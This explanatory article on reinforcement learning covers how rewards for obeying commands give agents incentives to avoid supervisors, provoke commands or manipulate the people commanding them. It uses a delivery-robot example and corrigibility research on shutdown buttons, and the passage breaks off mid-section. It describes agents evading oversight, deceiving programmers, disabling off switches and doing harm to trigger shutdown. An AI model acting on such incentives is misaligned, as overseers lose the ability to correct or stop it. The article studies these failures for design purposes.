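# Incentives to avoid, provoke or manipulate instructions when a reinforcement learning agent is rewarded for compliance

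## How commands can enter a reinforcement learning system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and language models. People often need to instruct such an agent while it is running, and sometimes to stop it. An obvious way to make it obey is to add reward when it follows a command or subtract reward when it doesn't. But the agent's own behaviour usually affects which commands it receives. A robot that loses reward for every order it ignores can raise its score either by obeying or by staying where nobody gives it orders.

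### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building and receives a reward of 10 for each delivery. A supervisor in the lobby may order it to stop and hand over the parcel, perhaps because she knows the address is wrong.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the usual formal description of such a task. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which for the robot includes where it is, whether it has the parcel, and whether the supervisor has spoken. The agent then picks an action, such as rolling forward, waiting or handing over the parcel. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. The robot's reward is 10 at the moment of delivery and 0 otherwise. An episode is one complete run, from the mail room until the robot delivers the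 parcel or gives it up. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may assign probabilities to several actions.

Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, in which later rewards may count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. A parcel with a reward of 10 would be worth 8.6 and 8.4 to these agents. Discounting therefore favours quick routes. Murphy also mentions that the agent acts as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step. Since chance plays a part in most tasks, training maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, including those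 where the supervisor is at her desk and those where she is not.

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so the supervisor is part of the robot's environment, along with the doors and the lifts. The probability that she speaks, given where the robot goes and what it does there, is part of the environment's dynamics, and training can exploit it just as it exploits a shortcut through the building.

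Language models can be described in the same terms. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the model's probabilities over next tokens.

### Four places for a command

A command is an instruction that a person gives while the agent is running, such as an order to stop. In their survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) contrast such instructions with general ones written beforehand as if-then rules. An if-then rule states when it applies, but the scope of a spoken "stop" depends on the situation. It might cover only this parcel, or every parcel that comes through the lobby today. Anyone who wants to score obedience must first decide which of these the command covers.

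The simplest way to give an agent a command is to include the supervisor's words in the state, so that the policy can respond to them. Murphy writes such a policy as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the current goal is g. Including the goal lets one robot serve many different orders. This makes obedience possible but does not ensure it. If only delivery earns reward, a robot that registers an order to stop still gets 10 for rolling on and nothing for stopping, so training will favour rolling on. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes how an agent that learns from both instructions and a reward function may at first do as the person says, but may later settle on a policy that only maximises reward, which frustrates the teacher.

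An override bypasses the policy. If the supervisor has a button that locks the wheels, the robot stops regardless of the action its policy selected. Najar and Chetouani make a similar distinction between instructing a robot, which leaves it free to execute the action or not, and controlling its joints directly, which always produces the movement. An override can also be partial. Their survey describes a 2004 system in which the robot executed k times its own action plus (1 − k) times its supervisor's, so the supervisor had full control at k = 0. An override produces the desired behaviour immediately, though some learning algorithms will still adjust the policy in response to the interrupted steps.

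A command can also be evidence about what the person wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many kinds of human behaviour, including pushing a robot away and turning it off, as choices that reveal something about the reward function the person has in mind. On this reading, the stop order suggests that delivering this parcel is worth less than 10 to the supervisor, so the robot should revise its estimate.

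The last place a command can enter is the reward. A compliance term is any part of the reward that depends on whether the agent obeyed a command, either a bonus for obeying or a penalty for disobeying. The survey's general formula for adding human feedback to a task is R′ = R + Rʰ, where R is the task's own reward and Rʰ is the part that comes from the person. Its early example for instructions is a 1992 system that reinforced whatever action the teacher proposed. A command can also define a reward instead of adding to an existing one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina et al., 2019) describes systems in which a separate learned module translates an instruction into a goal state and generates the reward for reaching it, so the command determines the agent's goal for the whole episode.

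Real designs combine these methods. A system with a compliance term nearly always takes the command as an input too, because an agent that cannot detect a command can obey it only by chance.

### Instructions and descriptions

How much an agent can learn from a command depends on what kind of statement it is. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which carry information about the policy, from descriptions, which carry information about the reward function. "Stop and hand it over" is an instruction, while "Parcels for the third floor are worthless this week" would be a description. The description would change what the robot should do in situations the supervisor never sees.

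In the task, a learner repeatedly chooses one of three mushrooms, and each mushroom's colour and texture add to or subtract from the reward. An instruction names one of nine mushrooms, and the learner picks at random if that mushroom is not on offer. A description gives the value of a single feature, for example that blue is worth −2. The speaker knows the true values and chooses an utterance for a horizon H, the number of choices the learner will make before hearing anything more. The worth of an utterance is its benefit for the present choice, weighted by 1/H, plus its average benefit over future choices, weighted by 1 − 1/H. With H = 1, only the present choice matters, and instructions did best in simulation, reaching the maximum possible average reward of 1.75. As H grew, descriptions overtook instructions because they generalise.

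People behaved much the same way. Of 119 recruits, 99 passed the attention and comprehension checks, and they gave 2,772 pieces of advice to imaginary tourists. All but three used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist had a single patch to visit and descriptions when more patches would follow. A learner that took the advice literally earned an average of 0.79 on future choices, compared with 0.94 for one that inferred which reward function and horizon would have led the speaker to give that advice.

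A stop order suits a supervisor who is watching and wants one thing to happen now, but it is a poor way to tell the robot what to do tomorrow unless the robot infers the reason behind it. The mushroom experiment is a contextual bandit, a task in which the learner's choices have no effect on the situations that come next. A mushroom picker therefore cannot provoke or avoid utterances, whereas the delivery robot can, so the results bear on what a command conveys but do not show which commands will arrive.

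### Policy shaping

Human feedback need not become reward at all. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating "right" and "wrong" as labels on the action the agent has just taken. Earlier systems typically turned "right" into +1 and "wrong" into −1 and added these to the reward. Policy shaping keeps a count instead. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state, and let C be the probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is a good one is then

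C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is 0.94. With C = 0.5 the labels are noise, and the probability stays at one half. The agent multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience of reward, and uses the product to choose its actions.

Griffith and colleagues compared policy shaping with adding reward in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. They measured scores as a share of the maximum reward relative to an agent without feedback. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. But when the teacher labelled half the actions and 80 per cent of the labels were correct, adding reward scored slightly higher in Pac-Man, 0.17 to 0.13.

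Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the exercise with 26 people, whose feedback produced better learners than a simulated teacher's did. They also explain why treating feedback as reward demands so much of a teacher. Suppose the robot blocks a doorway and then does several sensible things to clear it. If praise is reward, the supervisor must make her one rebuke outweigh all the praise that follows, or the robot will earn more reward by causing the problem and repairing it than by never causing it. She can instead judge each step as she sees it if praise means only that the action was a good choice in that state.

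Designers must also decide how the system should interpret silence. These teachers gave no feedback about 30 per cent of the time, and their data were less useful when the experimenters had told them that the learner would take silence for approval. Similarly, a supervisor who says nothing as the robot rolls past may approve of what it is doing or may not have seen it.

### Why reward reaches backwards

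The doorway is one example of how value passes back from later states to earlier ones. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. It equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows, and learning algorithms use this relation to update the values of earlier states. Suppose the robot receives a bonus for stopping when the supervisor tells it to. The bonus raises the value of being in the lobby after an order to stop. Since an order might come there, it also raises the value of being in the lobby before any order, then the value of the corridor that leads to the lobby, and so on back to the choice of route in the mail room. The designer meant to reward one act of stopping, but the bonus also changes the value of everything that makes such an act more likely.

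A policy-shaping label affects only the action it is attached to. Labelling a stop in the lobby "right" changes the odds of stopping there but adds nothing to the value of the corridor. Najar and Chetouani note this contrast and warn that agents given extra rewards instead can fall into "positive circuits", loops they repeat because each lap yields more reward. Most studies of this effect concern praise and criticism, but Najar and Chetouani expect it with instructions too, because the source of the reward makes no difference. Some researchers have therefore set the discount factor for human feedback to zero, so that the feedback counts only for the action it follows.

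One example of reward design in Sutton and Barto's chapter is a can-collecting robot that might get negative reward when somebody yells at it. The robot can improve its return by behaving better around people, but also by collecting cans in empty rooms, where nobody can yell at it.

Some of the effect remains even without a compliance term. A robot ordered to hand over the parcel loses its reward of 10, and that loss also lowers the value of the lobby. Any bonus or penalty for compliance is added to a gap in value that may already exist.

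### Avoidance, provocation and influence

Three kinds of behaviour can follow from this.

- Avoidance is acting so that commands become less likely to arrive or to apply. The robot takes the back stairs, where the supervisor cannot see it.
- Provocation is acting so that commands, or easier commands, become more likely. The robot circles the lobby until the supervisor tells it to stop, and collects the bonus for stopping.
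- Influence on the commander is changing what a person believes, wants or notices so that their commands or ratings pay the agent more. The robot announces that the parcel is urgent medicine, and the supervisor waves it through.

The false announcement also makes a stop order less likely, so the categories can overlap. Influence is distinct because it works through the person's mind, so closing the back stairs will not prevent it.

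An objective gives an agent an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the return the agent is trained to maximise. A designer can look for such incentives before training anything. They depend on both the objective and the environment, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. In their example, an agent that plays the video game Pong has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, although the score does not directly reward such shots. Similarly, the delivery robot's reward gives it an incentive to avoid the lobby only if the building has back stairs and taking them would reduce its return by less than the order would.

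A trained robot may not act on an incentive even when one exists. Krueger and colleagues, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the incentivised behaviour above chance level even with ample capacity and training, and revealed if it would. A myopic algorithm, which looks only at immediate reward, can hide an incentive that a longer-sighted one reveals. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because other incentives outweigh it. If a delivery robot has never used the back stairs, its objective may give it no reason to, or it may not have found the door yet. Because a negative result could also come from too little training or chance, Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that a learner could be expected to pursue any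 incentive revealed to it.

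## Working out what a command is worth to the agent

A designer who wants to add a compliance term can check it by calculating the value gap, which is the agent's expected return if a command arrives minus its expected return if none does. If the gap is negative, the agent gains by avoiding commands, and if it is positive, the agent gains by provoking them. The agent usually has to give up some reward to change the odds of a command, so the size of the gap matters as well as its sign.

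### Three options in the mail room

The delivery robot is in the mail room with a parcel worth 10, and it can do one of three things.

- It can stay on course through the lobby, where the supervisor will order it to stop with probability 0.5.
- It can avoid her by taking a back route that she never visits. The detour costs 1.
- It can provoke her by blocking the lobby, after which she is certain to order it to stop. This also costs 1.

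These numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real robot. To keep the sums short, later rewards count in full.

Let V be the return the robot collects after the supervisor gives the order. Staying on course yields 10 half the time and V the other half, so its expected return is 5 + 0.5V. Avoiding yields 9 whatever V is, and provoking yields V − 1.

| V | Stay on course | Avoid | Provoke | Best option |
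|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | Avoid |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Stay on course |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9 | 14 | Provoke |

With V = 0, the robot hands over the parcel and gets nothing for it. This happens when an override locks the wheels, or when there is a large penalty for disobeying and no bonus for obeying. With V = 10, a bonus exactly replaces the lost delivery. With V = 15, the bonus is worth more than the delivery, perhaps because the designer wanted to make sure of obedience, and the robot now does better by getting in the supervisor's way than by delivering parcels.

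V is the return from whichever response to the order has the higher return. If obeying earns a bonus b and delivering anyway incurs a penalty d, then V is the larger of b and 10 − d. Which of the two is larger determines whether the robot obeys, and V determines whether it steers, meaning that it acts to make an order more or less likely. With a penalty of 50 and no bonus, obeying is worth 0 and disobeying is worth −40. The robot would therefore stop whenever the supervisor told it to, but it takes the back route so that she never gives the order. With neither a bonus nor a penalty, the robot ignores the order, so V is 10 and it has no reason to steer.

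A designer therefore has to check obedience and steering separately. A designer who only counted how often a robot obeys the orders it receives would find nothing wrong with the one that faces the penalty of 50.

### When steering pays

The same comparison works for any numbers. Let U be the return if no command arrives and p the probability of a command if the agent stays on course. Suppose some other action changes that probability to q and costs c. Then the two expected returns are

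stay on course: (1 − p)U + pV

steer: (1 − q)U + qV − c

Subtracting the top line from the bottom one leaves (q − p)(V − U) − c. Steering pays when this is positive, so the rule is:

**An agent gains by steering when the value gap is larger than the cost of steering divided by the change in probability.**

The sign of the gap determines whether the agent avoids or provokes a command. Avoiding or provoking the supervisor reduces the robot's reward by 1 and changes the probability of a command by 0.5, so the robot does either only if the size of the gap exceeds 2. It avoids the supervisor if V is below 8, provokes her if V is above 12, and stays on course in between.

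That band narrows as the detours lose the robot less reward. If each detour loses it 0.5, the robot stays on course only for V between 9 and 11. At a loss of 0.1, the band runs from 9.8 to 10.2, and at zero loss only V = 10 works. A designer can't count on the loss staying at 1, because a robot that learns more about the building may find a quicker back route or notice that the supervisor goes to lunch at noon. A V that caused no trouble early in training can then fall outside the band even though nobody has changed the reward.

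The band also shifts with how often the command comes. Suppose the supervisor stops one robot in ten. The back route can then reduce the probability of an order by only 0.1, so the robot gains from avoidance only if V is below 0. Blocking the lobby raises the probability by 0.9, so the robot gains from provocation once V exceeds about 11.1. If she stops nine robots in ten, the thresholds are about 8.9 for avoidance and 20 for provocation. Emergency stops are normally rare, so a designer who rewards obedience to them should worry more about provocation than avoidance.

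### The shutdown-button model

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied a closely related problem for an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it builds new systems or modifies itself. The shutdown button involves a small part of this, since turning a system off is a crude form of correction.

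The model has three time steps. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then either press the button or do not. The agent observes which and takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The agent knows how likely a press is after each possible first action, and it picks the first action with the highest expected utility, taking into account what it will do afterwards. Utility here corresponds to the robot's return.

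Two utility functions go into the design. U_N is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want the agent to achieve, and it may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that satisfies five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
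3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. In the simplest version, U_S assigns c_high to shutting down and c_low to anything else. If c_high is greater than c_low, the agent shuts down after a press, so the combination meets the first desideratum.

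An agent with only U_S behaves the same whether the two possible rewards are 1 and 0 or 1,000 and 999, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the agent's choices. The constant does matter if the agent also has U_N, because the agent then compares c_high with what it could get from U_N if nobody pressed the button. The programmers therefore have to choose the level of the rewards as well as the difference between them.

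### If shutting down pays too little

Theorem 1 covers the case where c_high is low. Take a default first action, and let v be its value under U_N if nobody presses the button. Compare it with a manipulative action that makes a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers or physically keeping them away from the button. This action costs χ, so its value if nobody presses the button is v − χ. Let n be the probability that nobody presses after the default action, and n + δ the probability that nobody presses after the manipulative one. The expected utilities are

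default: n·v + (1 − n)·c_high

manipulate: (n + δ)(v − χ) + (1 − n − δ)·c_high

The manipulative action gains δ(v − χ − c_high), because it moves probability δ from the pressed case to the unpressed one. It loses nχ, because it also lowers the utility the agent would have had anyway in the cases where nobody was going to press. The gain exceeds the loss whenever

c_high < v − χ − nχ/δ

Soares and colleagues conclude that every such action has a threshold below which the agent will prefer it to the default. For the robot, v is 10, χ is 1, and n and δ are both 0.5, so the threshold is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, the same as before.

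### If shutting down pays too much

Theorem 2 is the counterpart for a high c_high. This time the manipulative action makes a press more likely, again at a cost χ. Soares and colleagues leave the proof to the reader as symmetric, but it is worth writing out because the costs do not fall symmetrically. Let ε be the increase in the probability of a press, so that the probability of no press falls to n − ε. The manipulative action gains ε(c_high − v) and loses (n − ε)χ, so it beats the default whenever

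c_high > v + (n − ε)χ/ε

Blocking the lobby makes the order certain, so n − ε is 0 and the threshold is 10, whereas the robot calculated 12. The figures differ because U_S depends only on whether the agent finally shuts down. In this model, the utility lost through manipulation therefore counts only if nobody presses the button, which cannot happen once the robot has blocked the lobby.

The correct figure depends on how the reward penalises steering. If blocking the lobby drains the battery and the reward subtracts battery use in every episode, the robot loses 1 whether or not the order comes, and the upper threshold is 12. If the only penalty is for later delivery, an order to stop makes lateness irrelevant, and any bonus above 10 favours provocation. A designer who relies on the penalty to deter steering therefore needs to know whether it still applies after a command.

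Provoking a shutdown can be harmful even though the agent ends up switched off. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers press a shutdown button when the system is behaving badly. An agent that gains a lot from a press but cannot reach the button itself might therefore do deliberate harm until somebody presses it. The robot would block the lobby for the same reason.

The two theorems do not cover all manipulation, and some actions that fit their conditions are innocent. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that spends extra effort making sure a new subsystem is corrigible. This effort lowers the agent's utility under U_N and may reassure the programmers, making them less likely to press the button, but they would want the agent to do it. The designer can calculate which actions the agent has an incentive to take, but still has to decide whether they are objectionable.

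### Closing the gap

The same results hold outside shutdown problems. An online explainer, *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, derives them from casino bets. A gambler with even odds of winning $100 or $10 expects $55. If the casino offers to raise the chance of the larger prize to 75 per cent but cut that prize to $90, the gambler should accept, because the expected winnings rise to $70. If both prizes are $100, however, the gambler has no reason to give up money to shift the odds. Cutting one prize to $90 in return for a 75 per cent chance of winning the other lowers the expected winnings from $100 to $97.50.

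For the button, this means setting c_high to the most the agent could get from U_N if nobody pressed it, which is 10 in the robot's case. Soares and colleagues add that a value close to this may be good enough when manipulation is hard, but that it must be closer as manipulation gets easier, just as the robot's band narrows around V = 10.

But a fixed payment can match only one level of U_N. If the robot's payment stays at 10 and its parcel is worth 30, staying on course yields 20 and the back route yields 29, so the robot avoids the supervisor. If the parcel is worth 2, staying on course yields 6 and blocking the lobby yields 9, so it provokes her. A designer who knows only the average value of a parcel could set the payment to match it and get a robot that avoids orders when its parcel is valuable and seeks them out when its parcel is worth little. Soares and colleagues therefore also study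 a payment that adjusts to what the agent would otherwise have earned, which has its own problems.

### A theorem without expected utility

The calculations so far assume an agent that maximises an expected number. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed that much weaker assumptions lead to the same conclusion, so a real agent may behave no better even if its choices fit no such formula.

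His agent chooses between three actions: Leave, which leaves the button alone, Prevent, which makes a press less likely, and Cause, which makes one more likely. The actions change only the probability of a press. They cost nothing and have no effect on what follows once the button has or hasn't gone down. In the robot's terms, both detours are free. Thornley describes the agent by its preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each, and he imposes six conditions:

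- Option Set Independence: which of two lotteries the agent prefers does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, and uses the prediction to evaluate its present actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between two futures that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause.
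- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between outcomes that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the unpressed outcome and Cause if it prefers the pressed one.

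The proof starts from Backward Induction, which implies that the agent treats each action as a lottery over two outcomes, pressed and unpressed. Since the agent doesn't care how it reached an outcome, it values each outcome the same whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each outcome. If the agent prefers the unpressed outcome, Better Chances implies that it prefers the action with the lowest probability of a press, which is Prevent. By the same argument, an agent that prefers the pressed outcome prefers Cause.

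This doesn't depend on how strong the preference is. When a detour doesn't reduce the robot's reward, even the smallest value gap is enough, which agrees with its band shrinking to a point in that case. A robot that plans ahead and reliably maximises its return meets all six conditions, as long as no part of the reward depends on the attempt to steer.

Thornley's theorem describes what a trained agent does given its preferences, while the steering rule describes what a reward favours. A designer who wants to apply the theorem to a reward therefore has to assume that training will produce an agent whose preferences match that reward.

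### How often a gap arises and what an agent will pay

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that it is hard for such an agent to be useful. For example, an agent might have the job of discovering facts, in either a short run or a long one, with between 0 and 5 facts to find in each. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive, do not depend on the other options and cover every pair of outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of run to the other, so it has a reason to prevent or cause a button press.

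The reason is the same as for parcels of different values. If a short run with 3 facts is exactly as good as a long run with 2, then it must be better than a long run with 1. A designer can make the agent indifferent between one pair of outcomes, but an agent that distinguishes finely between outcomes will still have preferences between other pairs. Thornley later explored dropping the requirement that the agent rank every pair of outcomes, and developed this idea into a training method.

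Real steering requires the agent to give something up, but Thornley shows that a reasonably patient agent would give up a lot. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and gets nothing after a shutdown. It will then forgo all 50 of today's facts if that prevents a shutdown tonight. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would make that trade. With the more typical factor of 0.99, it would give up 99 facts today to keep tomorrow's 101. Heavier discounting would reduce such sacrifices, but it would also make the agent worse at any task that takes time.

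### Charging for the attempt

Another response is to penalize steering, which amounts to breaking the condition called Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. With V = 0, the robot's value gap is −10 and the back route changes the probability by 0.5, so by the steering rule the total penalty on that route must exceed 5 to deter the robot from taking it. The route already carries a penalty of 1, so adding 5 would be enough. For a parcel worth 100, the total penalty would have to exceed 50.

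Thornley raised two doubts about training an agent to dislike manipulation. The dislike may be too weak, so that an unusually large opportunity outweighs it, as the larger parcel outweighs the charge of 5. It may also be too narrow, since an agent that has learned not to block people's access to the button could still give them misleading reasons not to press it, make promises or threats, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that do not respond to the real one. Training against each of these tricks might produce a general aversion to manipulation or only an aversion to those particular tricks, and Thornley argued that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell which.

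Soares and colleagues object to such a penalty even where it works. If a value gap remains, the agent still gains by finding a form of manipulation that the penalty does not cover, so the designer is relying on the agent's search for ways around its overseers to fail. They would rather remove the reason for the search. Judging by the robot's numbers, they seem right to put this first, because a penalty on the back route changes the value of one action, whereas closing the value gap removes the gain from every route that only changes the odds of a command. But a penalty is much easier to add, and it widens the range within which an imperfectly matched compensating reward does no harm.

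### Preferences that depend on the request

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out an important kind of agent, one whose preferences depend on what it is asked to do. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk than leave it, but he drops it when told to. Thorstad adds a step to Thornley's model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the button. Once asked, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between complying and resisting. It violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem does not apply to it. The request may also change what the agent believes about the consequences of carrying on.

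Thorstad's objection has some force against its main target, the claim that AI systems would be hard to shut down in a catastrophe. It is less helpful to the designer of a compliance term, because the robot chooses the back route before anyone gives it an order, and a reward for obeying the orders it receives attaches no value to orders it never hears. An agent that respected the supervisor's wishes in general would go through the lobby so that she could stop it, but an ordinary compliance term does not train an agent to do this.

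Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent never cause a shutdown request, since an agent about to do great harm should encourage one. For example, a robot with failing brakes should try to get itself stopped. But a bonus of 15 is a problem because the robot gets the same reward when its brakes are fine.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, worked out what form this kind of conditional preference must take. In their model, a person either wants the robot to shut down or does not, and the robot can block a shutdown or cause one. They assume the person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so total utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. If the shutdown part has a fixed value, the robot cannot respect both the wish for shutdown and the wish against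 it in every task. The shutdown part must depend on what the person has asked for, with a bonus when the robot's state matches the request.

They also note that a robot could fail to learn this if its training data record which outcomes people preferred but omit whether those people had asked for a shutdown. The robot will then learn whichever preference is more common and apply it whether or not someone has asked for a shutdown.

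The bonus has to be larger than anything the robot could gain on the task by ignoring the request. It must exceed 10 for one parcel and 100 for ten, so no finite bonus is enough for every number of parcels. An infinite bonus would not work either, because infinity plus 10 is no better than infinity plus 5, and the robot could no longer tell a good delivery from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the robot compare options first by whether they match the request, and use the task reward only to break ties.

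This solves the problem of obedience, but the model leaves out steering because the person's wish is fixed before the robot acts. If the robot in the example gets a bonus of 11 for doing what the supervisor wants, delivering yields 21 when she gives no order. When she orders it to stop, obeying yields 11 and disobeying yields 10, so it obeys. The value gap between receiving the order and not receiving it is still −10, because the robot gets the same bonus in both cases. The lobby route is worth 16 and the back route 20, so the robot still prefers the back route. Ranking obedience above delivery doesn't change this, because the robot follows her instructions perfectly on both routes. The expected return from deliveries then breaks the tie, at 9 for the back route and 5 for the lobby.

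## Penalising disobedience, and how agents avoid being commanded

The simplest compliance term is a penalty for disobeying. If the delivery robot ignores the supervisor, a large enough penalty will make it obey any order it receives. But no penalty of any size will make the robot go through the lobby and stop when she tells it to.

### What each size of penalty produces

As before, the robot gets 10 for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for taking the back route, and the supervisor orders it to stop on half its trips through the lobby. After an order, the robot gets 0 if it obeys and 10 minus the penalty if it delivers the parcel anyway. V is the larger of these two rewards.

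| Penalty | V | Return via lobby | Return via back route | Robot's choice | Response to any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | Lobby | Disobey |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | Back route | Disobey |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 9 | Back route | Obey |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 9 | Back route | Obey |

With a penalty of 1, the robot goes through the lobby and ignores the supervisor. With a penalty of 5, it takes the back route, and would still deliver the parcel if she met it there. With a penalty of 12, it would stop for her, but it still takes the back route, and raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't change this behaviour.

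This is because an obedient robot never incurs the penalty but still loses the delivery, however large the penalty is. The value gap is −1 with a penalty of 1, −5 with a penalty of 5, and −10 with any penalty of 10 or more. By the steering rule, the robot gains from avoiding commands once the penalty exceeds 2, but it obeys them only once the penalty exceeds 10. A designer who raises the penalty gradually will therefore get avoidance before obedience. A similar gap gives agents in grid worlds, which are small simulated mazes, a reason to disable their own off switch.

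A penalty can be enough if avoiding orders greatly reduces the agent's reward or if orders are rare. For example, locking a door so that the detour reduces the robot's reward by 6 would keep an obedient robot in the lobby. But with a parcel worth 30, the robot would accept a reduction of up to 15, so it would take the back route again.

### When the agent makes mistakes

If the robot sometimes fails to obey, increasing an already large penalty gives it more reason to avoid the supervisor. Suppose its brakes fail on one order in a hundred, so that it delivers the parcel by accident. With a penalty of 12, its average return after an order is 0.01 × (10 − 12), or −0.02. With a penalty of 1,000, it is −9.9. The value gap almost doubles, to −19.9, and the robot would accept a detour that lowered its return by nearly 10 to stay out of the lobby.

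The problem is likely to be worst early in training, when agents try random actions and therefore disobey often. If the robot learns to avoid the lobby at that stage because of the penalties, it also gets no further practice at obeying.

An early experiment with a social robot had a similar result. Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, used data from a humanoid robot that greeted people in places such as cafeterias. The robot could wait, look towards a person, wave or offer a handshake. One neural network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow each action. A second network chose the actions and received a reward of 1 when all three predictions were right and a penalty when all three were wrong.

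The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and three volunteers judged whether the resulting choices were what a person would do. A penalty of 0.1 gave the best results. With high penalties, the network mostly chose to wait and rarely looked towards people. Waving or offering a handshake can change what people are doing, which makes their reactions harder to predict. The network therefore reduced its penalties by leaving people alone. Qureshi and colleagues penalised wrong predictions rather than disobedience, but their network, like the fallible delivery robot, could either get better at the penalised task or avoid situations where it might fail.

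### Making a rule stop applying

The delivery robot avoids orders by going where nobody gives them. An agent under a standing rule cannot avoid it this way, but it can sometimes bring about one of the rule's exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the term norm avoidance for making a rule inapplicable and then doing what it forbade. People do this too. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owning a dog was a way around the restrictions on going outside.

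The main example in Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) is a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, which forbids eating ghosts even though eating them raises the score. Neufeld trained an agent on this version, using a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from formal rules) to check the agent's actions and punishing each one that broke the rules. Neufeld reports that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment.

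Alcaraz describes a version with one exception, which allows Pac-Man to eat an orange ghost next to him to protect himself. Eating that ghost still earns points, so the agent gains by walking up to orange ghosts. A larger punishment would not stop this, because the agent never triggers it.

The formal definition rests on the difference between non-compliance and violation. An agent is non-compliant whenever it does what a rule forbids. A rule is "defeated" when an exception applies to it, and non-compliance is a violation only if the rule is not defeated. Ordinary punishments cover violations. Norm avoidance is non-compliance with a defeated rule when the agent has no good excuse, and Alcaraz recognises two excuses:

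- Something other than the agent defeated the rule, and the agent cannot reach its goal in a way that complies with it.
- The agent defeated the rule on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the rule in force.

Taken literally, his wording requires both excuses at once. This is hardly possible, because the first needs an outside cause and the second needs the agent to be the cause. In his test cases, either excuse is enough.

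### Working out who defeated the rule

To apply the definition, the agent has to know whether it was responsible for defeating the rule. Alcaraz has it learn a separate value, Q_D(s, a, n), for each state s, action a and rule n. This value comes from a signal that is −1 when the rule is defeated and 0 when it is not. The agent is responsible if it takes action a when some other action x was available for which

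Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

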